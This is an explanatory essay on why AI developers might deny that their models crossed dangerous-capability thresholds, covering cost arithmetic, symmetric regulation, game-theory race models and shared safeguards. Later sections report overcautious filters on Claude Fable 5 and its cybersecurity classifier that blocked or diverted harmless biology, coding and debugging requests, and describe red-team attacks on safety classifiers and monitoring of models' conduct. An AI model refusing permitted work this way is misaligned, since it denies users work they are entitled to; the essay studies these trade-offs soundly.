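# Reducing the cost to AI developers of admitting dangerous capabilities

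## What a developer gives up by admitting a dangerous capability

A capability threshold is a preset level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards on a model. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models or ones close to them, test new models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing AI research without human scientists. The developer usually also interprets the results. If it concludes that its model has crossed a threshold, it takes on expense and trouble that a rival with an equally capable model avoids by concluding that its own has not. Some proposals would reduce the burden of admitting the capability, and others would have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. A competing view is that the burden can remain as long as a false denial would leave the developer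 worse off than an admission.

### Who sets the thresholds

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several ways to set a threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and size of the harm. Aviation regulators set such a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable accident record to estimate from. A capability threshold specifies something the model can do. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computing power is and are easier to measure than risk, and most companies have settled on this kind of threshold. The Forum left open how to determine whether a model has crossed one.

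By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", while Google DeepMind calls its own "Critical Capability Levels". Lawmakers have started to require thresholds but let developers set them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

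Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has some of the most detailed thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists whose expertise such a project would otherwise need.

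The threshold for automated research is harder to define, and Anthropic has revised its wording more than once. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. "Double" here means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain in one year (9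 × 9), not an 18-fold gain.

### From a test to a finding

One important kind of test for biological weapons is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the gap between the groups' scores gives the estimate of uplift. Removing the safeguards matters because the threshold concerns everything the model can do, including what the finished product would refuse to do. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) shows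 that the company also runs automated tests and has specialists probe its models by hand.

Assessing research ability requires a different mix of evidence. When METR (2026), an outside evaluator, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also drew on its knowledge of earlier models and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days.

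All this ends in a threshold finding, a conclusion about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a typical pair of findings: the company judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and held this judgment "with some uncertainty". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, have the final say on the risk report, a periodic document that sets out the models' dangerous capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Outside reviewers may criticise the report in public but cannot overrule it.

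Here, an admission means that a developer reports to a regulator or the public its own finding that its model has crossed a threshold, or that it can no longer show the model is below one. Anthropic made the second kind of admission when it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" dangerous help to people with basic scientific training. A false denial is a finding that the model is below the threshold when the developer's evidence does not support it, so an honest mistake based on good evidence does not count.

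### What follows from a crossing

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures to reduce the model's danger. For CB-1, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists filters that scan requests and answers in real time, manual vetting of customers who want exemptions from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work. At CB-2, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. At the automated research threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying conduct by staff or the models.

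The company may also have to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under early versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Its reason was that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still commits to some delays, but they depend on its competitors. It will hold back a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or until its protections match those of competitors who can all make a strong case for safety.

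Anthropic may also go ahead on the grounds that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger (a marginal risk argument). If that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. What a developer gives up by admitting a dangerous capability therefore depends partly on what it has promised to do afterwards. A company can make honesty easier by promising less, but this weakens the response that the finding was supposed to trigger.

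### The four costs

The price has four parts, each with a letter for the arithmetic below.

Safeguards (S) cost money to build and run, and they lose sales when they interfere with harmless work. S includes only safeguards that the developer would not have installed anyway. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Safeguards cost much more at higher capability thresholds. In a post on its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) called the cost of its CB-1 protections reasonable but doubted that it could build the strongest protections alone, citing a report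 in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

L is what the developer loses to rivals that admit nothing. Customers can move to a model with fewer restrictions, and competitors can release products while the developer works on safeguards. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported an example of such a delay in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which covers Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models. L is unusual among the four because it depends on other companies' conduct. Most of it would vanish if every developer with a comparable model bore the same restrictions at the same time.

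A written admission adds to a developer's legal exposure (E). A claimant who sues over harm often has to show that the company could have foreseen it, and a dated document in which the company describes the danger is useful evidence of that. E covers only the exposure that the admission adds, because a developer whose model contributes to a disaster may face lawsuits whatever it wrote beforehand.

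Lastly, a developer that admits a dangerous capability may become the target of government action (G). Officials who read that a model can help to make weapons may investigate its developer or restrict the model's sale, while leaving alone an equally capable model whose developer reported nothing. A measure that applied to both companies would still burden them, but it would not give them a reason to keep quiet.

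### When admitting is the cheaper course

A false denial avoids all four costs at first. Its own cost comes later and only if someone exposes it. Call the chance of exposure p, and let F, the penalty, stand for everything that would follow: fines, damages, cancelled contracts, and the safeguards that the developer would then have to install in a hurry. The expected cost of denying is p × F. A developer that looks only to its own interest admits when

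S + L + E + G < p × F

The harm that an unguarded model might do to other people enters this inequality only to the extent that it affects p or F, so the better option for the company can be worse for everyone else.

Suppose, as an invented example, that S = 40, L = 60, E = 30, G = 20 and F = 400, all in millions of dollars, and that p = 0.2. Admitting the capability costs $150 million. Denying it costs 0.2 × $400 million = $80 million on average, so a self-interested developer denies it.

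| Change | Cost of admitting | Expected cost of denying | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 80 | Deny |
| Remove L | 90 | 80 | Deny |
| Share safeguards, so that S = 15 | 125 | 80 | Deny |
| Remove E | 120 | 80 | Deny |
| Remove L and share safeguards | 65 | 80 | Admit |
| Double p to 0.4 | 150 | 160 | Admit |

The gap to close is 70 and the largest single cost is 60, so no measure that reduces only one cost is enough. Removing L and cutting S together would close the gap. Sharing safeguards and removing E together would not, because admitting would still cost 95. Raising the chance of exposure would close the gap without reducing any of the costs, provided that p exceeds 0.375, where p × 400 equals 150. Removing L lowers that threshold, so p would have to rise only from 0.2 to just above 0.225. These results depend on the numbers chosen. A developer with 100 at stake in lawsuits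 and little to fear from rivals would respond to different measures.

The proposals affect different parts of the inequality. A symmetric requirement, which applies equally to all developers with comparable models whatever each says about its own, lowers L, and perhaps G as well if officials no longer single out the company that made the admission. Sharing safeguards lowers S. A safe harbor, a legal rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, lowers E. Punishing false denials, while leaving the penalties for admission in place, aims to raise p or F. Giving the decision to an outside body removes the choice that the inequality describes, because the body's determination is a finding that binds the developer. The developer would still have a motive to influence what evidence the body sees.

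### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some people tell the truth even when it hurts them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He is describing his own company, but a model that leaves out such motives entirely will predict too few admissions.

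Candour can also benefit a developer. Amodei writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He sometimes sees a similar effect on customers. This gain reduces the left-hand side of the inequality, and in the invented example it would have to exceed 70 to change the outcome.

A formula that treats the developer as one person leaves out its employees, who complicate a false denial. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees get the complete risk report, ways to report violations anonymously, and protection from retaliation. People who have read the evidence may object or resign, which harms the company even if no outsider hears of it, and if they go public, p rises.

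The inequality also assumes that the developer knows the truth and chooses whether to tell it, but often the developer does not know. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results do not establish that the risk is high. This uncertainty lowers p, because outsiders will struggle to show that the evidence did not support a denial. It also lets a company with money at stake interpret an unclear result in its own favour without anyone lying.

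## Binding every developer to the same requirements

Symmetric requirements are meant to reduce L, the business that a developer loses to rivals that admit nothing, which was the largest cost in the invented example. If every comparable model had to have the same safeguards, customers could not switch to a less restricted one, and no competitor could release one while the honest developer was still building its filters.

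### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the fullest case for binding every developer to the same requirements. It argues that catastrophic risk from AI "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers ...". A developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research, so the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to plan for.

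GovAI reports that Anthropic gave a second reason for rewriting its policy. The earlier versions gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because a crossing could have forced very costly protections or a pause.

Other companies have taken a similar position. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's view that the social value of some protections is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts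 from that exchange.

Anthropic has kept its own plans separate from its recommendations for the industry through four revisions since February, the latest being version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The gap between the two widens as models become more capable. At CB-1, the lower biological and chemical threshold, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. At CB-2, it promises to extend its present protections to more uses, but it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the filters or steal the weights. At the automated research threshold, the recommended argument must also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and teams backed by leading states.

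A common regime might reduce S, the cost of safeguards, as well as L. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest attackers outside the regime, and developers inside it would not have to protect their weights from theft by one another. The saving would be modest if hostile states remained outside.

GovAI objected in March 2026 that a company with this diagnosis should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was. In June, Anthropic published proposals for laws that would cover all large developers, and these show that the effect of such laws depends heavily on their details.

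### What brings the duty into force

A law can apply to every developer and still leave L unchanged. Suppose a statute requires any company that finds its model has crossed CB-1 to install filters, vet customers and guard the weights. The duty depends on the developer's own finding. A company that admits the capability has to comply, but a competitor with an equally dangerous model can deny the capability, avoid these requirements and sell to customers annoyed by the first company's filters.

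Under a different trigger, one developer's admission would bind every developer with a comparable model to the same requirements. To compare the two rules, suppose developers A and B both have models that have crossed the threshold, and each faces the costs from the earlier example: S = 40, L = 60, E (legal exposure) = 30, G (government action) = 20, and an expected penalty of 80 for a false denial. Each cell gives A's cost and then B's, in millions of dollars.

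| A | B | Each finding binds only its maker | One admission binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits | Admits | 90, 90 | 90, 90 |
| Admits | Denies | 150, 80 | 90, 120 |
| Denies | Admits | 80, 150 | 120, 90 |
| Denies | Denies | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |

Under the first rule, A does better by denying, whether B admits or denies. If B denies, admitting costs A 150 and denying costs 80. If B admits, A no longer loses customers to an unrestricted rival, but admitting still costs 90 (S + E + G), compared with 80 for denying. B faces the same choice, so both deny. The table understates the advantage of denying, because it leaves out the business that a company that denies would win from one that admits.

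Under the second rule, admitting costs A 90 whatever B does, because B must install the same safeguards. If B admits, A must pay 40 for safeguards even if it stays silent, and silence still risks the penalty of 80, so A admits too. If B is silent, A saves 10 by staying silent as well. Both companies admitting and both staying silent are therefore stable outcomes, and the companies prefer silence. The rule removes L entirely but, on these numbers, does not produce a first admission. It does reduce the gap between the costs of admitting first and staying silent from 70 to 10, so cutting E or G by slightly more than 10 would now be enough to make A admit first.

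The figure of 120 is probably too high, because a company that already has the safeguards in place is less likely to suffer a disaster that exposes its denial. If the expected penalty disappeared altogether, silence would cost B only 40 after A's admission. Each company would then want the other to speak first, since E and G fall on the one that does. A single admission puts safeguards on both models, so safety doesn't require both companies to speak. But even one admission is hard to get, and a larger group gives each member more reason to wait for somebody else.

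A law could also base the requirement on size, mandating safeguards for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to install them whatever they found, so an admission would add only E and G, which total 50 in the example, well below 80. The penalty would shrink too, since an exposed developer would already have safeguards and wouldn't need to install them in a hurry. But at a 20% chance of exposure, an admission would still be cheaper as long as F exceeds 250. Because size is a poor guide to danger, however, some harmless models would carry expensive filters and some dangerous ones would escape the requirement.

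For that reason, proposals tend to use size to decide who must test and report, and to impose heavier duties only after a later finding. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research), publish a summary of the results and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, and suggests that lawmakers may then want a threshold based on capabilities.

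The framework deals less neatly with what happens after a worrying result. One of its options would let a government agency seek fines, or a ban on further releases, if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. A developer's frank risk assessment could therefore give the agency grounds to act against it. Under a "consistent treatment" clause, however, the agency should hold all covered models of equivalent capabilities "to the same standards", and favour or penalise no developer on grounds unrelated to its evaluation record or its models' dangerous capabilities. But another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Suppose developer A reports a significant risk, while developer B and its evaluator report none in an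 equivalent model. An agency bound by both clauses could act against A but would have no grounds to act against B.

Basing the requirements on an outsider's finding would avoid this, provided that the outsider examined both models to the same standard. If it examined only models whose developers had raised an alarm, the requirements would still depend on developers' own findings.

If one developer's admission binds every developer with a comparable model, someone outside those companies also has to decide which models are comparable. Lawmakers could presume that any model that matches the first developer's model on agreed tests has also crossed the threshold, unless its developer proves otherwise. Ambiguous evidence, which normally helps a company deny that its model has crossed the threshold, would then count against the company.

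### When companies wait for one another

Without a law, a developer can promise to match what others do. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments. The first two cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold, so they don't make it easier to admit that a model could help someone make biological weapons.

The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In that case, Anthropic has promised to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that its lead is significant. To apply this, the company must know which models its competitors have trained but not released.

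The second commitment applies when the industry is already careful. Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed, if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have a highly capable model can make strong arguments for safety. This condition is very hard to meet because it covers all such competitors, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

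The third commitment requires less and applies more widely. When a competitor introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. To act on this commitment, Anthropic needs evidence about one measure at one company, and the competitor might well publish that evidence out of pride.

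Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Williams and colleagues explain that developers keep some protections confidential for commercial or security reasons, and that testing a finished product does not reveal everything done before its release. Public claims about a model may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that nobody can compare with another company's. Even a developer can be uncertain about its own model, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, but this helps only with the models they agree to share.

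Game theory suggests that delay in seeing what rivals do is itself damaging. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that profit from advancing a technology while raising the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they go no further than a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. With intermediate delays, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

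If every developer adopted Anthropic's second commitment, which takes this form, each could wait for strong evidence of the others' precautions, and none would be the first to supply it. Better monitoring does not always help. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that the other may never stop, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Stopping becomes sustainable again only when detection is fast enough.

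Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms that can slow down or speed up at will while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the profits, the firms' own interest rules out unrestrained racing, even without a law. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both possible equilibria. But if a firm can hide its internal capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. An early, believable admission would shorten that hidden period, a benefit to competitors that the cost inequality leaves out.

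### Rivals' models as a reason to do less

A developer can also use a marginal risk argument to justify weakening its safeguards to match its competitors'. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework set the most conditions. The company would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, and only if lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

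Meta's February 2025 framework applied the idea at an earlier stage, when deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. A model reached the company's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means a rival's equally dangerous product could put Meta's model below the threshold even if its capabilities stayed the same. A company could then honestly say its model had not crossed the threshold, and the public would learn nothing about the capability.

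Anthropic's current rules allow the company to cite low marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, as a reason to go ahead without a safeguard. Even then, the company undertakes to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. When it relies on marginal risk to go ahead, its risk report must compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

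Williams and colleagues doubt that the argument often holds, even on its own terms. For misuse, it holds only if would-be attackers know about the less guarded product, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to be met, since models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one poorly controlled model carries a 1% chance of a loss of control, adding a second such model roughly doubles that chance.

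Their further criticism, the "boiling frog" dynamic, would apply even if every company judged its own contribution correctly. Each decision looks small against a baseline that includes everyone else's earlier decisions, and nobody is responsible for the sum. To use invented numbers, if ten successive decisions each raised the total risk by 5%, together they would raise it by 63% (1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63). Safeguards can also drop suddenly when several companies cite the same weakly guarded rival and loosen theirs together. A symmetric requirement would remove this justification, because no developer it covers could lawfully offer the less guarded model that the others cite.

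### What the formal models find

Economists have built several models of companies competing over a dangerous technology. The companies in these models choose how fast or how cautiously to proceed, but not whether to report a threshold finding, so the results are relevant to L but barely to E or G.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. In the model, looser restrictions make a developer's product stronger and improve its chance of winning a prize. They also raise the probability of a catastrophe that harms everyone, which depends only on how loose the loosest developer is. A company that is more careful than its loosest rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger. This leads it to relax its restrictions, and in equilibrium every developer is equally loose.

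How loose depends on one company alone. Let v be the value of winning to the developer that cares most about it, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe; let a measure how strongly a small technical advantage decides the contest; and let N be the number of developers. If danger rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium short of maximum looseness is

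q = 1 ÷ (1 + [N² ÷ (N − 1)] × [(1 + v/N) ÷ (a × v)])

With two developers, v = 0.1 and a = 3, this gives about 7%. If one developer comes to value victory at half the loss from a catastrophe (v = 0.5), the figure rises to 23%, even though the other's preferences have not changed. If v stays at 0.1 but small advantages become far more decisive (a = 30), it reaches 42%. Maximum recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, and its outcome is worse than any of these.

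In this model, a requirement that binds every developer except the most reckless one would leave the danger unchanged, because the danger is assumed to depend only on that developer. If each poorly guarded AI model adds some danger of its own, as Williams and colleagues argue, partial coverage has some value.

Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, provided that v is no greater than 1. With a = 30 and v = 0.1, the probability of catastrophe falls from 42% with two developers to 32% with five, because a slight loosening is less likely to win the prize when there are more rivals. A year later, he and two colleagues at the University of Chicago reached the opposite result with a different model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial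 general intelligence, AI that performs a wide range of tasks at or beyond human level. When the industry's fixed resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

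The models give conflicting results on the number of developers, so it would be unwise to base policy on having more or fewer of them. They also differ on what one careful company can achieve. It achieves nothing in Polborn's model, but in the Chicago model, a company that credibly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

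*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches an intermediate result, in which rivals slow only part of the way when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all. In its scenario, three labs racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes into research would stretch the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cut that chance to about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on research, would cut it only to about 54%. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of real risk. Equal safeguards would stop customers from leaving for a less restricted product, but a lab could still gain by being first to the next model. The part of L that comes from delay would therefore remain unless the rule also covered the pace of development.

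### Could a leader admit early to burden its rivals?

If one developer's admission binds every developer, a company might use an admission to hurt its competitors. A leader that had already built its filters might announce that its model had crossed the capability threshold just when a smaller rival could least afford to build filters. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

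In the example, suppose that A already has most of the safeguards and would pay only 10 more for the rest. Admitting the capability then costs A 60 (10 + 30 + 20), less than the 80 it expects to pay for denying it, and B has to spend 40 on its safeguards. The prospect of burdening a competitor may be an unattractive motive, but it leads A to tell a truth it would otherwise have withheld. If both models really have crossed the threshold, both should have the safeguards.

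A company far ahead of its rivals gains much less from the tactic, because the rule covers only comparable models. If it admits a capability nobody else has yet, it will be the only one restricted until the others catch up. A company may also support common rules without wanting to hurt anyone. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the Harris summary that firms may favour regulation because shared constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

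Exaggeration is the harder problem, because a company can admit merely that it can no longer rule a capability out, which requires little proof. A rival with better tests might be able to rule the capability out for its own model, and would resent having to install safeguards because of another company's uncertainty. It would need a quick way to contest the requirement. The *Advanced AI Framework* would let developers challenge an agency's remedies through expedited judicial review. A similar right could apply here, with the company that made the admission also required to show its evidence.

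Such a right would not settle how to treat smaller developers. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work, and a fixed cost of $40 million is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. But if a small developer has a comparable model, exempting it from the safeguards would let customers switch to it, and the other developers would face L again.

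## Sharing the safeguards

A small developer would need an exemption less if it could get the required safeguards cheaply and ready to use. It would also have less reason to deny that its model had crossed a threshold, because admitting this would no longer commit it to months of work. Sharing is meant to reduce S, the cost of safeguards, but in the invented example this was enough only when L, the loss to rivals, also disappeared.

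How far S can fall in practice depends on its parts, which include the engineering work to build and test the safeguards, the extra computing for every request, and customers' frustration when a filter refuses harmless requests. A company that borrows another's filter avoids much of the engineering work, but it still has to run the filter, and the filter's mistakes will still frustrate its customers.

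### What a filter costs to run

The best-measured safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI model that checks the main model's requests and answers and stops dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow (explaining school chemistry, for example) and what to block (help with acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model then produced example requests and answers of both kinds to train the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the share refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

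The best evidence that the classifiers worked came from a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and in more than 3,000 hours none of them found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the version behind the 0.38-point figure. Sharma and colleagues assessed that version with automated attacks.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that needs much less computing. They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which made the filter harder to fool but increased the computing it needed by half. Then they added a screening stage before it. In the final design, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it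 needs almost no extra computing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier instead of refusing them itself, so its false alarms use some computing but do not annoy customers.

| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
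| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic. In 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness, the lowest rate of the four systems.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would require roughly 1% more computing if the company applied it to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. This fits the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. For a hypothetical company that spends $500 million a year on answering requests, the cost of the extra computing would fall from about $119 million to $5 million.

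By Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of queries with the previous generation to 0.05% with the new one. That is much less than the 87% drop reported in Anthropic's post, which compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 sample. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. All these rates are very low, though. At 0.05%, the filter stops one query in 2,000, including any it is right to stop.

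### When the filter has to cover more

That rate is for a filter aimed at a narrow set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on its answers. They intervened in just under 5% of sessions at most. The two figures use different units. If each session had 20 queries, a rate of one query in 2,000 would affect about 1% of sessions. The broader coverage probably explains much of the remaining difference. Anthropic said it was no longer certain a narrow filter was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at practical science.

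When a request set off a filter, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, which is less annoying for users than a refusal. But almost no biology questions reached Fable 5 at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company did this deliberately, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It accepted more wrongful blocks to launch earlier, increasing S to reduce L.

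Making the filter more precise took several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology interventions by about 85%. It helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but the filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic has been setting up vetted access for professionals in these fields, who are valuable customers.

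Cybersecurity followed a similar course. A classifier that Anthropic added in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one account, without sales figures, but it describes the loss developers fear. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1, released in September, still intervene more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

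Computing is therefore no longer the main expense. A company that adopted a shared filter would also get its false alarms, which become more common as the filter has to cover more kinds of danger.

### The work of building and testing

None of the published accounts gives the cost of the engineering, but they indicate its scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past the filters. Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for such discoveries in the trial of its first prototype.

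The work also took time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this class only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It released a comparable model generally in June, once it judged its safeguards strong enough. A developer that already had a suitable filter might have shortened this two-month wait, although it would still have had to test the filter on its own model.

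### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. A simple keyword search let more than 90% of the documents through. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

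Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. It took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost less than $12,000 at $4 an hour. The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model trained on the same text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

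The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), far fewer than a frontier model, and their makers did not intend them to compete with the best models of that size. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a document they were given.

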